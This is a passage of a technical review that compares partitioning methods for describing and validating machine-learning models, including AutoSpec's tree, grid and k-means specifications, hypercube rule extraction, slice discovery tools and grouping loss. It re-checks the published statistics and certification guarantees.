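The spiral counts add up to 540 test points, but the paper describes a data set of 900, and the 30% used for testing would be 270. The 540 can't be the 60% used to draw the regions, because the k-means boxes miss 66 of them and a bounding box can't miss a point it was drawn around. Either the data set was larger than described or the split was different. The ranking probably still holds, since the tree failed on 4 points, the grid on 33 and k-means on 95.

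### Where the average gain comes from

Jin and colleagues report that the tree improves F1 over the second-best method by 68% on average. The relative gains on individual tasks, calculated from their F1 scores, vary widely.

| Task | Best alternative to the tree | Gain of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral | Grid | +2.9% |
| Network speed | Grid | −4.1% |
| Intrusion detection | K-means | +6.7% |
| Radio beams | K-means | +263% |

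The mean is 67%, but it falls to 1.8% without the radio task. The published 68% may come from comparing the tree with k-means instead of the grid on network speed, which gives 68.5%. The abstract gives 73%. Jin and colleagues first posted the paper in September 2024, but the version with these results cites a preprint from December 2024, so either the 68% or the 73% may be left over from an earlier draft.

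The tree did well on the radio task only by comparison. Its precision was 43%, so it was wrong about 25,550 of the 45,000 test points. Its F1 score was higher, at 60, because there are no gaps between its leaves, which makes its recall 100%. With full recall, a precision of $p$ gives an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$, which is higher than $p$ unless every statement is right. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that both methods do much worse on this task and attribute this to the number of features.

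The size of the gain also depends on the paper's definition of recall, which does not count points that the list covers but gets wrong. On the radio task, k-means has a recall of 11% by this definition, although its boxes covered 24% of the test points. If we replace recall with coverage in the F1 formula, the k-means score on that task rises from 17 to 29. The tree's gain on the task then falls to 106%, and its average gain over the four tasks falls to 28%.

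Precision on the radio task differed much less, at 38% for k-means and 43% for the tree. The k-means boxes, where they applied, were therefore nearly as accurate as the tree's leaves. K-means did worse mainly because three quarters of the test points fell in no box.

A simple repair for uncovered points is to give them the output of the nearest region. Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *Achieving Complete Coverage with Hypercube-Based Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Techniques*, tested several ways of measuring the distance. In one test on power-plant data, four boxes grown by ITER covered only 58% of the test points. Their predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.62, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions account for. When the nearest box also supplied predictions for the remaining points, $R^2$ was between 0.60 and 0.65, depending on the distance measure. When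 those points instead received a single default prediction based on the whole data set, $R^2$ fell to 0.31.

If the same repair left the precision of k-means on the radio task at 38%, its F1 would be 55, the tree's gain would be 9%, and the average gain over the four tasks would be under 4%. That assumption is far from certain, because the power-plant data have four features rather than 4,096, and points outside every box may well be harder to predict than points inside. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the published gain comes from gaps between boxes and little from mixed labels, which Jin and colleagues describe as the fundamental limitation of k-means.

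### Why the grid may have won on network speed

On network speed, precision was 78% for the grid, 72% for the tree and 70% for k-means. Each region's constraint is the interval within one standard deviation of the mean, which contains about 68% of normally distributed values however good the regions are. All three precisions are fairly close to 68%, so they may depend more on this interval rule than on the regions.

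Better regions can lower precision under this rule. Suppose 90% of the values in a region are normally distributed around 0 and the other 10% around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. Together they have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3.2, so the interval runs from −2.2 to 4.2 and contains 89% of the values. If a tree separates the two groups perfectly, each new region has an interval 2 units wide instead of 6.3, which is far more informative, but precision drops from 89% to 68%.

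The 20% limit on interval width doesn't prevent this. If the outputs range over 50 units, the limit is 10 units, and Jin and colleagues would keep both the mixed region and the separated ones.

The grid may therefore have scored best because its regions were better or because its intervals were wider. The paper doesn't report the average interval width, which would help to settle this. A fairer score would be the share of new points within a fixed distance of their region's mean, say 5% of the range, because a region that mixes different values could not then score better by having a wider interval.

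It is not certain that the generated specifications used intervals, because Jin and colleagues also divided the speeds into ten equal classes to compare these specifications with ones written by people. A tree that predicted these classes would have covered every point, since there are no gaps between leaves and the majority rule never discards a leaf that contains data. The tree missed 183 points, which suggests that Jin and colleagues used the interval rule and discarded a few leaves for being too wide.

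The specifications that experts wrote by hand had the highest precision on this task, 90%. They cover only histories that rise, fall or stay level. For example, if the last four speeds were in classes 0, 2, 4 and 6, the next should be in class 8. Such histories make up 41% of the test points, which gives an F1 of 54. They are presumably easier to continue than erratic ones, so a fair comparison of precision would score the generated lists on the same 41%. The experts could not write any specifications for intrusion detection or the radio task because there were too many features.

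### How many regions each method had

A method that can use more regions has an advantage, and the grid could use far more than k-means. On network speed, the grid had up to 10,000 cells and k-means had 100 boxes. On the spiral, the grid had up to 100 cells and k-means had 30 boxes. The grid beat k-means both times, but we can't tell whether it would have done so with the same number of regions.

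The paper doesn't report how many specifications any method produced, so the tree's size is unknown. On network speed, the depth limit of 30 hardly restricted the number of leaves, since it allows about a billion for only 1.6 million points. The same is true of the deeper trees on the other two tasks, and the paper mentions no other stopping rule. A tree with 50,000 leaves would produce a list far harder to read than one with 50.

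Very small leaves could also have lowered the tree's precision on network speed. If a leaf holds two points and the interval uses the population standard deviation, it runs exactly from one value to the other, and a new value from the same distribution falls inside it only a third of the time. A leaf with one point has an interval of zero width. Since the tree still reached 72%, it probably had few such leaves, unless many of the recorded speeds were identical, as they would be on an idle connection.

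Intrusion detection gives the best evidence for the tree. Both methods covered nearly all test points, the output constraints were single labels, and the tree made 288 errors against 87,124 for k-means. Scoring rules are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Extra regions may have helped the tree, but k-means could not simply have added more clusters, because smaller clusters miss more new points. Judging whether the 89% precision of k-means is good would require knowing what share of the connections was benign, because a list with the single entry "benign everywhere" would have that share as its precision.

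### GridEx, ITER, CReEPy and CART

Researchers in Bologna and Urbino have compared related methods for describing a model's outputs. GridEx subdivides regions only where the outputs vary, ITER grows boxes from small starting cubes, and CReEPy draws boxes around clusters but uses the outputs to choose among them. None of the methods is a plain uniform grid or plain k-means.

Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a unified model for symbolic knowledge extraction with hypercube-based methods*, used the iris data, which give four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They trained a classifier on half the flowers. It assigns a flower the most common species among the nine most similar training flowers. They then used each method to extract rules from the classifier.

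| Method | Rules | Accuracy on the true species | Agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 3 | 95% | 95% |
| ITER, best setting | 3 | 94% | 97% |
| GridEx, best setting | 3 | 94% | 97% |

The test set had 75 flowers, so the difference in agreement was about two flowers. The rules were also very similar. All three methods separated *setosa* from the rest at a petal length of about 2.2 to 2.6 cm. To separate the other two species, CART cut at a petal width of 1.75 cm, while ITER and GridEx cut at a petal length of 4.7 or 4.8 cm. ITER's rules were the hardest to read because each included bounds on all four measurements, although a bound on one was enough.

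The settings mattered much more than the choice of method. Over eight settings, ITER's accuracy ranged from 84% to 94% and GridEx's from 69% to 94%. GridEx's worst result came from its longest list, which had eleven rules. Cutting petal length into 5, 8 or 10 parts in one round gave 87%, 94% and 87%, so accuracy depended on where the cuts fell, as it did for the uniform grid on the 16 points. The comparison slightly favours ITER and GridEx, because Sabbatini and colleagues picked the best settings by their scores on the test flowers and tried only one setting for CART.

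A later iris experiment is no more decisive. Sabbatini and Calegari compared CReEPy with the other methods, and nearly all the F1 scores on the true species were between 0.94 and 0.97. The exception was a version of CReEPy whose rules used only petal length, which scored 0.90. When the rules could also use petal width, CReEPy scored 0.97, as high as any other method.

#### Constants against formulas

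The same study includes six regression tasks from an EU project, in which a model predicts the cost, memory use or running time of two systems, Anticipate and Contingency. The study also tests GridREx, a version of GridEx that fits a linear formula in each region instead of using a single value. The table shows the mean absolute difference between each method's predictions and the model's, with the number of rules in brackets.

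| Task | Features | GridEx, constants | CART, constants | GridREx, formulas | CReEPy, formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate, cost | 5 | 14.6 (5) | 14.7 (4) | 2.0 (5) | 1.5 (3) |
| Anticipate, memory | 1 | 14.7 (5) | 17.0 (4) | 3.2 (5) | 3.3 (2) |
| Anticipate, time | 1 | 15.0 (5) | 12.9 (4) | 6.6 (4) | 7.9 (3) |
| Contingency, cost | 5 | 28.6 (5) | 25.1 (4) | 24.6 (4) | 26.8 (4) |
| Contingency, memory | 1 | 2.3 (4) | 2.3 (4) | 2.3 (4) | 2.3 (2) |
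| Contingency, time | 1 | 3.1 (5) | 3.8 (4) | 0.7 (5) | 0.7 (2) |

Sabbatini and Calegari conclude that CReEPy predicts better than CART, and they rightly attribute this to its linear formulas. The table allows a fairer comparison, between methods with the same kind of rule. Among the methods whose rules predict constants, GridEx came closer to the model on three tasks and CART on two, and they tied on one. CART used one rule fewer than GridEx on five of the six tasks. Among the methods whose rules use formulas, GridREx came closer on three tasks and CReEPy on one, but CReEPy needed fewer rules on five.

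Replacing constants with formulas had a larger effect than changing the regions. On the first task, it reduced the GridEx family's error from 14.6 to 2.0, while using CART's regions instead made almost no difference. Comparing two partitions is therefore of little use unless both have the same type of output constraint. However, formulas don't suit a specification that must state a fixed interval.

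No method described the model well on the fourth task. The model's average error was 1.5, but every list differed from the model by more than 24, so the order of the four methods hardly matters. Also, four of the six tasks have only one feature, which removes most of the problems that distinguish the strategies. Sabbatini and Calegari had already published the same regression results in their 2023 workshop paper on CReEPy, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

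On the power-plant data, Sabbatini and Calegari report an $R^2$ of 0.98 for GridEx with three rules, 0.97 for CReEPy with four and 0.93 for GridREx with nine, and they name GridEx the best of the group. But GridEx predicts a single constant for each rule, and three constants can account for at most 89% of the variation in an output that is evenly spread over its range. An $R^2$ of 0.98 would require outputs that fall almost entirely into three narrow bands. It is also strange that GridREx did worse than GridEx, since it uses formulas and has three times as many rules. The GridEx and GridREx columns may have been swapped. If so, a method with formulas again did best.

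### Splitting data for kriging

A comparison from engineering tests k-means and trees on more equal terms. It uses them to split data for kriging, an interpolation method that predicts an output from the known outputs, usually giving more weight to nearby points, and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Kriging's training time grows with the cube of the number of points, so splitting the data into ten equal parts and fitting a model to each makes training about 100 times as fast.

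van Stein, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-based Kriging Approximation Algorithms for Complexity Reduction*, tried four ways. They used k-means, fuzzy clusters (a relative of k-means in which clusters overlap), Gaussian mixtures, and a regression tree whose leaves served as the parts. For each data set, all four methods had the same range of numbers of parts, from 2 to 32 on the smaller ones and up to 128 on the largest. As a baseline, they also fitted one model to a subset of the data and ignored the rest.

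The comparison used three real data sets and eight artificial functions with 20 features each. The table gives $R^2$ for the real data and three of the functions. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Data | K-means | Fuzzy clusters | Gaussian mixture | Tree | Subset, no split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.826 | 0.696 | 0.839 | 0.851 | 0.784 |
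| Power plant | 0.937 | 0.916 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.948 |
| Robot arm | 0.894 | 0.570 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Schaffer function | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.369 | 0.672 | 0.321 |
| Rastrigin function | 0.947 | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| H1 function | −0.082 | −1.125 | 0.527 | 0.977 | 0.676 |

The tree had the highest $R^2$ on all eleven data sets, though it tied with the Gaussian mixture on the power plant. On the five functions not shown, the tree scored between 0.981 and 1.000, and the three clustering methods scored between 0.947 and 0.997. The tree also did best on ten of the eleven data sets when the score took the stated uncertainty into account. On the eleventh, the power plant, k-means and the Gaussian mixture both did better.

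K-means did surprisingly badly. On eight of the eleven data sets, splitting with k-means gave a lower $R^2$ than leaving out part of the data.

K-means may have done worse than the tree partly because of how it combines predictions. The tree uses only the model for the leaf that contains the new point. K-means averages the predictions of all its models, giving more weight to those with lower estimated uncertainty, so a model trained on a distant cluster can spoil the result if its uncertainty estimate is too low. The Gaussian mixture also averages, but it weights each model by how likely the new point is to belong to that model's cluster, so distant models count for little. Like k-means, it forms clusters without using the labels, yet on the robot arm it scored 0.996, against 0.894 for k-means and 0.999 for the tree. Much of the tree's lead over k-means on the real data could therefore come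 from using only the local model.

On some of the artificial functions, the labels do seem to matter. On the Rastrigin function, the Gaussian mixture was no better than k-means, while the tree reached 0.998. The tree had its largest lead on the H1 function. H1 by definition depends on only two inputs, so presumably 18 of the 20 features had no effect on the output. A tree can avoid splitting on such features, but clustering uses all of them to compute distances.

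The scores in this study show that cutting by output can produce parts that are easier to model, even when the number of parts is limited in the same way for every method. They don't measure how readable or accurate a list of boxes would be, because each part contains a flexible model rather than a single statement.

### Cutting one feature at a time

Labels can also help decide where to cut a grid. *Supervised and Unsupervised Discretization of Continuous Features* (Dougherty, Kohavi and Sahami, 1995) compared binning, which ignores the labels, with methods that use them to choose where to cut each feature. One of these methods uses entropy, which, like Gini impurity, measures how mixed the labels are.

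They also gave the pre-cut features to C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm that normally finds its own thresholds. Cutting by entropy in advance significantly improved C4.5's performance on two data sets and did not significantly reduce it on any, even though C4.5 could no longer adjust a threshold to the region it was cutting. This suggests that much of the benefit of labels comes from choosing good thresholds for each feature over the whole data set. A grid could use such thresholds too, but it would still have to avoid cutting too many features at once.

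### Where the rankings agree

The most consistent result is that the tree beat or equalled clustering on all fifteen data sets in AutoSpec and the kriging study, though the margin on network speed was small and AutoSpec did not give the two methods the same number of regions. CReEPy's lead over CART doesn't contradict this, because CReEPy uses the outputs to choose its boxes and its lead came mostly from linear formulas.

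The order of grids and trees is less clear. The tree did better than the grid on the spiral and worse on network speed, and GridEx and CART were about equal on the iris data and the regression tasks. These tasks have one to five features. In the earlier GridEx tests, which went up to 11 features, the tree generally predicted better. With 78 or more features, the only attempts to run a grid timed out, so there is no grid result to compare.

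The grid's two wins over k-means are weak evidence in its favour, because it had up to 3 times as many regions in one case and up to 100 times as many in the other. It is at least plausible that k-means would have done better against the grid with equal numbers of regions, since the map-making study from Denmark needed far more squares than merged land units to reach the same purity.

Rerunning the AutoSpec experiment could settle several of these points with little effort. The rerun would store only the grid's occupied cells, give every method the same number of regions, assign uncovered points to the nearest region and add a list with a single region as a baseline. On network speed, it would also score all methods by the same fixed tolerance. The ranking on network speed could easily change, since the three methods were within eight percentage points of each other in precision. It probably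 would not change on intrusion detection, where k-means would have to avoid 99.7% of its errors to match the tree.

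## Does the answer change when the aim is to find where a model fails?

When the label is the model's error, or the size of that error, a useful region is one where errors are concentrated, even if it mixes true labels. Suppose a model is right on the lower half of the 16 points and wrong on the upper half. The cut at $x_1 = 0.3$, which suited the true labels, doesn't help because the error rate is 50% on both sides. A tree grown on the errors cuts $x_2$ at 1.5 and isolates them. K-means with two clusters also isolates them, because the boundary between correct and incorrect predictions happens to fall at the widest gap in the data.

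A list of failures can also leave out most of the input space, and its regions can overlap. Specifications for overlapping regions can contradict each other, but two overlapping regions can both have a high error rate without contradiction. The errors should come from held-out data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their mistakes there reveal little about new inputs.

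### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presented Slice Finder, a tool that looks for regions with short descriptions where a model performs poorly. A slice is the set of data points that meet a few conditions, such as "country is Germany and age is 20 to 30". If the conditions are ranges of numbers, the slice is a box bounded on only some features, like a leaf near the top of a tree.

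The tool compares the average loss $\psi$ in a slice $S$ with the average loss in the rest of the data, $S'$. The usual loss is log loss, which is zero when the model gives the true label a probability of 1 and 0.693 when it gives it a probability of one half. The gap between the two averages is divided by the typical spread of individual losses to give the effect size,

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi(S) - \psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}} ,$$

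where $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_{S'}^2$ are the variances of the losses inside and outside the slice. An effect size of 1 means that the averages are one standard deviation apart.

In the paper's main example, a random forest predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its log loss is 0.35 over 30,000 people, but 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women. The effect size for men is 0.28, so individual losses must have a standard deviation of about 0.68, and the losses of the two groups overlap heavily. People in professional occupations have a higher loss (0.45) than men but a smaller effect size (0.18), because they are compared with the rest of the data, which has an average loss of about 0.33, while men are compared with women, whose loss is 0.22.

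A slice must also pass a significance test, Welch's t-test, which checks whether chance could explain the gap. Large slices pass easily. The statistic for men is about 23, far above the 1.6 needed at the 5% level, and if the 30,000 people were split in half, an effect size of 0.02 would be enough to pass. Slice Finder therefore requires a minimum effect size as well. It ranks the slices that pass both tests by fewest conditions, then by largest size, and omits any slice that only adds conditions to one it has already reported.

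### Why a tree misses overlapping slices

Chung and colleagues compared three ways of proposing slices. The first treats each k-means cluster as a slice. The second grows a CART tree on the model's misclassifications and checks its regions level by level. The third, lattice search, starts with every slice that has a single condition. It reports those that pass, adds one more condition to each of those that don't, and repeats until it has found enough.

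The tree's weakness is that it puts each point in only one leaf. Suppose a vision model for cars is tested on 2,000 journeys, 500 for each combination of day or night and rain or dry weather. It fails on 5% of journeys on dry days and on 30% of all others. "Night" and "rain" are then equally good slices, each with 1,000 journeys and an effect size of 0.30. A tree has to split on one of them first. If it splits on night, rain appears only in the slice "day and rain", which has 500 journeys and an effect size of 0.19. The effect size is lower because the comparison group now includes rainy nights, where the model also fails 30% of the time. With a threshold of 0.25, lattice search reports both slices, while the tree reports only "night" and gives a reader no reason to suspect rain.

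Lattice search can also find errors that depend on two features jointly, such as the same-side pattern that a greedy tree misses, because it examines pairs of conditions even when neither is suspicious alone. But someone must first divide numerical features into ranges, while a tree finds its own thresholds.

#### The experiments

Nobody knows all the real weak spots of a model, so Chung and colleagues planted some. They generated data with two features and two classes that a model could separate perfectly. They then picked random slices, which could overlap, and flipped each label inside with 50% probability. They scored each method by how well the points in its reported slices matched the points in the planted ones. Lattice search did better than the tree, and clustering did much worse than both, even when the researchers kept only clusters with a large enough effect size. The ranking was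 similar when they planted slices in the census data. The paper gives these results as curves, without exact values. The test somewhat favours lattice search, because the planted slices were defined by conditions on features, which is what lattice search looks for.

They also looked for existing weak spots, with a minimum effect size of 0.4. Besides the census data, they used 984 credit-card transactions, half of them fraudulent, with 29 features each. The clusters had an average effect size of about zero, which they take as evidence that grouping similar inputs doesn't help users find problems. This evidence is weaker than it seems because clusters divide up the whole data set. If some are worse than the rest, others must be better, so the average will be near zero almost regardless of how well the clusters isolate failures. The other two methods listed only slices with effect sizes above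 0.4, so it would have been fairer to compare them with the worst few clusters.

On the census data, the tree and lattice search both easily found ten slices with similar effect sizes, but the lattice search slices were larger. On the credit-card data, the tree found at most seven slices, because its leaves became too small to divide. The top five slices for the census data show how the two lists differ.

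| Method | Slice | Conditions | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice search | Married | 1 | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| | Husband | 1 | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| | Wife | 1 | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| | Capital gain of 3,103 | 1 | 94 | 0.87 |
| | Capital gain of 4,386 | 1 | 67 | 0.94 |
| Tree | Married | 1 | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| | Unmarried, with a certain range of capital gains and less education | 4 | 7 | 0.58 |
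| | Unmarried, well educated, 28 or older, working over 44 hours | 5 | 855 | 0.43 |
| | Unmarried, well educated, under 28, with a large capital loss | at least 5 | 5 | 1.07 |
| | Unmarried, with the most education, 28 or older, working up to 44 hours | 6 | 101 | 0.47 |

Both methods found the same main slice. After that, the tree could describe only unmarried people, and two of its slices contain seven people or fewer. The slice with seven would probably fail the significance test, since its statistic is only about 1.5 if losses vary equally inside and outside it. It is listed because every slice was assumed to be significant in this part of the study.

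The other list is easier to read but repetitive. Husbands and wives together number 13,869, or 99% of the number of married people, so three of the five entries presumably describe nearly the same group. When groups can overlap, a search can find both "rain" and "night", but it can also report the same problem several times.

### Keeping the search affordable

The number of possible slices grows exponentially with the number of conditions, but people rarely want to read slices with more than three or four conditions. With 78 features in ten ranges each, there are 780 slices with one condition, about 300,000 with two and 76 million with three. A full grid would have far more cells, $10^{78}$, because each cell restricts every feature, while a slice leaves most of them unrestricted.

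In *AutoSlicer*, Liu, Rosen and Suganthan (2022) distributed this search over many machines and tried to examine fewer slices. Their iterative strategy skips every narrower version of a slice that is already significant or too small. Their priority strategy also orders the search, adding conditions first to the slices that came closest to being significant. They allowed up to three conditions per slice and ran all strategies on the UCI census data.

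| Strategy | Slices examined | Weak slices found | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slices | 63,861 | 303 | 412,000 |
| Iterative | 29,079 | 316 | 213,000 |
| Priority | 30,308 | 374 | 50,800 |

The exhaustive strategy found the fewest slices because the significance tests use random resampling, so their results vary between runs. On two larger data sets, only the priority strategy finished within eight hours. Some of the slices found may be false alarms, since running tens of thousands of tests at a 1% threshold produces hundreds of false alarms even if the model has no weak spots.

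Starting with the most promising slices is also risky. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that adding a condition to a slice can raise or lower the model's average performance but can never add points. A search can therefore safely abandon a slice that is too small, but a slice with ordinary performance may contain one where the model does very badly. The priority strategy may find a problem like the same-side pattern late or never.

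*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) describes a safer way to skip slices. For each slice, the method calculates the highest score that any narrower version could reach. If this is below the scores of the best slices found so far, the search can ignore the narrower versions without missing a better slice. With one scoring measure, this cut the search of a credit data set from about an hour and a quarter to under ten seconds. The time saved varied greatly between measures, and on small data sets the extra calculations sometimes made the search slower.

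### The worst slices are often accidents

*SubROC* also shows how misleading the top of such a list can be. It studies models that rank people, for example by their risk of a disease, and measures performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Siegl and colleagues first searched for the slices whose AUC fell furthest below that of the whole data set. Each slice was defined by at most four conditions and contained at least 20 people. They then tested the top five slices on separate data.

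The full method makes three changes to the search. It multiplies the drop by the slice's size and by a measure of how balanced the two classes are. It subtracts the best score of any slice with fewer of the same conditions, so an added condition must improve the score. Finally, it keeps only slices where the model does worse on the separate data than it does on random groups with the same size and class balance.

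| Data set | Mean size, basic | Mean AUC drop, basic | Passed, basic | Mean size, full | Mean AUC drop, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 25 | 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 0.05 |
| Adult | 27 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 0.06 |
| Bank | 22 | 0.83 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 0.16 |
| Credit | 24 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 0.12 |

The basic search found slices where the model seemed to rank nearly everybody the wrong way round, but only one of the 20 passed the test. In the Census slices, about 4% of people belonged to the rarer class, which is one person in a slice of 25. The AUC of such a slice depends entirely on where the model ranks that one person. All the slices from the full method passed, but their problems were much milder. On a fifth data set, with only 690 people, no slice passed when AUC was the score.

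Siegl and colleagues also planted a weak spot by reversing the model's ranking for 54 people in the Adult data, which lowered the AUC in that group from 0.90 to 0.10. The full method ranked the group first, while the basic search didn't include it in its top ten. The choice of score mattered too, since even the full method missed the group when they replaced AUC with either of two other measures of ranking quality.

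The slices still repeat one another. On the Adult data, the average overlap between the top five slices rose from 0.48 to 0.61 with the full method, where 1 means identical slices. The rule about added conditions doesn't identify "husband" as a narrower version of "married", because the two conditions use different features.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) is similarly cautious about search results. It used SliceLine, another slice-finding program, on the errors of language models and found groups with error rates as high as 95%, but it presents these groups only as candidates. It also warns that a slice defined by several conditions isn't evidence that each condition contributes to the errors.

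The same methods can compare two models if we replace the loss with the difference between the models' losses. Chung and colleagues suggested this for deciding whether a new model is safe to release. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for differences between language models because it is often unclear whether a generated text is wrong. *CASPER* (2026) applies slices to regression testing, where developers check that a change to a system built on a language model has not broken anything. For images, *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes weak spots by concepts instead of raw features, but this needs complete and accurate concept annotations.

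### When errors cancel at the same confidence

A high loss doesn't prove that a model could do better, because some outcomes are hard to predict. Men's incomes may be harder to predict than women's from the census features with any model. The slices planted by Chung and colleagues are an extreme case, because their labels are coin flips and no model could be right more than half the time except by luck.

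Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, separate the two causes of loss for models that state a confidence. Let $S$ be the confidence that some outcome will occur, and let $Y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Let $Q$ be the true probability for the given input and $C$ the average of $Q$ over all inputs with the same confidence. For squared error,

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = E[(S-C)^2] + E[(C-Q)^2] + E[(Q-Y)^2] .$$

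The first term is the calibration loss, which is zero if the outcome's frequency matches the confidence at every level, so that it occurs, for example, for 70% of the inputs with a confidence of 0.7. The second is the grouping loss, which arises when inputs with the same confidence have different true probabilities. The third is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model could not avoid.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a set of inputs, half of them in a region where the true probability is 0.6 and half in a region where it is 0.8. The average true probability is 0.7, so the calibration loss is zero. The confidence is off by 0.1 on every input, which gives a grouping loss of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The irreducible loss is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ in one region and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ in the other, or 0.20 on average, so the total loss is 0.21.

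A search for high losses would report only the first region, where the average loss is 0.25, and miss the second, where it is 0.17. Yet the model's confidence is off by the same amount in both, too high in one and too low in the other. The loss is higher in the first region only because outcomes there are harder to predict. To find both regions, we should use the difference between outcome and confidence, $Y - S$, as the label.

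#### Why a partition gives only a lower bound

We can't observe the true probability for a single input, but we can estimate its average in a region from how often the outcome occurs there. These averages show differences between regions but not within them. Suppose half the inputs in the region at 0.6 have a true probability of 0.4 and half have 0.8. Then a quarter of all inputs with a confidence of 0.7 have a true probability of 0.4, and the rest have 0.8. The grouping loss is $0.25 \times 0.3^2 + 0.75 \times 0.1^2 = 0.03$. The original two regions reveal 0.01 of this, and the other 0.02 is hidden within the first region. The hidden part is a variance and can't be negative, so no partition can overstate the loss if we know the averages exactly.

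A poor partition may give a bound of zero, as it would here if both regions averaged 0.7. With two regions, the bound equals the variance reduction that CART maximises when it chooses a cut, so a tree grown on the outcomes searches directly for the cuts that raise the bound most. K-means can find such cuts only if the true probability happens to differ between clusters.

With limited data, the estimate can be too high. If every region holds 30 points and the true probability is 0.7 everywhere, the observed shares still vary by chance, and this variation alone produces an estimated grouping loss of about 0.007. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract this noise. They also use half the data to grow the tree and the other half to measure the outcomes in its leaves, and they correct for binning similar confidences together. In simulations with a known grouping loss, their corrected estimate came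 close to the true value when the partition was fine enough, while the uncorrected one was much too high. They recommend about a dozen points per region.

They then tested pre-trained image networks on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. They also tested BART, a language model, on identifying the topics of questions.

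| Model and data | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, at least | After recalibration, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, renditions | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT B-16, renditions | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary photographs | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| BART, familiar topics | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Recalibration makes the same adjustment to all inputs with the same confidence, so it can't lower the confidence of some while raising that of others. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny had almost no calibration loss on the renditions, but a grouping loss of at least 0.039 means its confidence was still typically off by about 20 percentage points. Judging from the images, the tree's regions partly reflected how realistic a picture was and what kind of rendition it showed. The problem was much smaller or undetectable on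 data like the models' training data.

These experiments provide less evidence about the choice between clusters and trees. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also divided each confidence level with k-means, using two clusters and the same split of the data, but they show the results only in diagrams and don't estimate grouping loss from them. Their simulations support finer partitions, and the match with CART's criterion supports using the labels, but the paper doesn't measure how much the labels help.

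## How far can the accuracy stated for each region be trusted?

A specification that is right for 97% of the points in a data set may be right less often on new inputs, because the data are only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how much less often. Take $N$ independent points, and let $\hat a$ be the share of them for which a statement is right and $a$ the true share among all inputs from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

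$$a \;\ge\; \hat a - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. Halving the margin takes four times as many points.

Jin and colleagues use this inequality to certify every specification they generate. With 50,000 points and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.547 percentage points, so if they measure an accuracy of 97%, they can certify a true accuracy of at least 96.45%. The margin is the same for every region, no matter how few of the points fall inside it.

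### Why bad regions pass too

It is odd that a region with ten points should get the same margin as one with ten thousand. The explanation lies in the definition of accuracy. Jin and colleagues count a point as an error only if it lies in the region and its label breaks the output constraint, so every point outside the region counts as correct. If a region holds a share $w$ of the data and its statement is right for a share $p$ of the points inside, then

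$$a = 1 - w(1-p) .$$

A region that holds 0.1% of the data and is always wrong has an accuracy of 99.9%. With 50,000 points, any region with less than 0.547% of the data meets its guarantee whatever its statement is, because even if all its points are wrong, they can't lower the accuracy by more than the margin.

More data make the margin smaller, but larger datasets are usually divided into more regions. For intrusion detection, Jin and colleagues drew the regions from about 1.6 million data points, which gives a margin of 0.097 percentage points. They used 1,000 clusters, so the average cluster held 0.1% of the data, barely more than the margin.

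Jin and colleagues check the guarantees on test data with a measure called the pass rate. For each specification, they draw 100 random subsets of the test set, each a tenth of its size, and compute the accuracy on each subset. For a guarantee with 95% confidence, the specification passes if the accuracy reaches the certified level in at least 95% of the subsets. The pass rates range from 97.15% to 100% across all methods and tasks, from which they conclude that the guarantees are robust.

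The tree for the radio task had a pass rate of 100% even though it was wrong about 57% of the test points, which shows how little the pass rate means. The regions for that task came from about 90,000 points, so the margin at 95% confidence is 0.41 percentage points. If the tree had 500 leaves with equal shares of the errors, the errors in each leaf would amount to 0.11% of the data, well within the margin. A tree with up to 70 levels could easily have more than 500 leaves.

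The published rates also don't fit the definition. K-means had 30 clusters on the spiral data, so a single failure would lower the pass rate to 96.7%, but the published rate is 99.47%. This could be the share of all pairs of a specification and a subset that reached the certified level, since 2,984 of 3,000 pairs is 99.47%, or it could be an average over several runs.

### Accuracy among the points inside

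Someone with an input in a particular region needs to know $p$, the precision within that region. The bound on $p$ uses only the $m$ points inside the region, so the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. With 50 points, the margin is 17 percentage points, so a statement that is right for 45 of them has a measured precision of 90% but a certified precision of only 73%.

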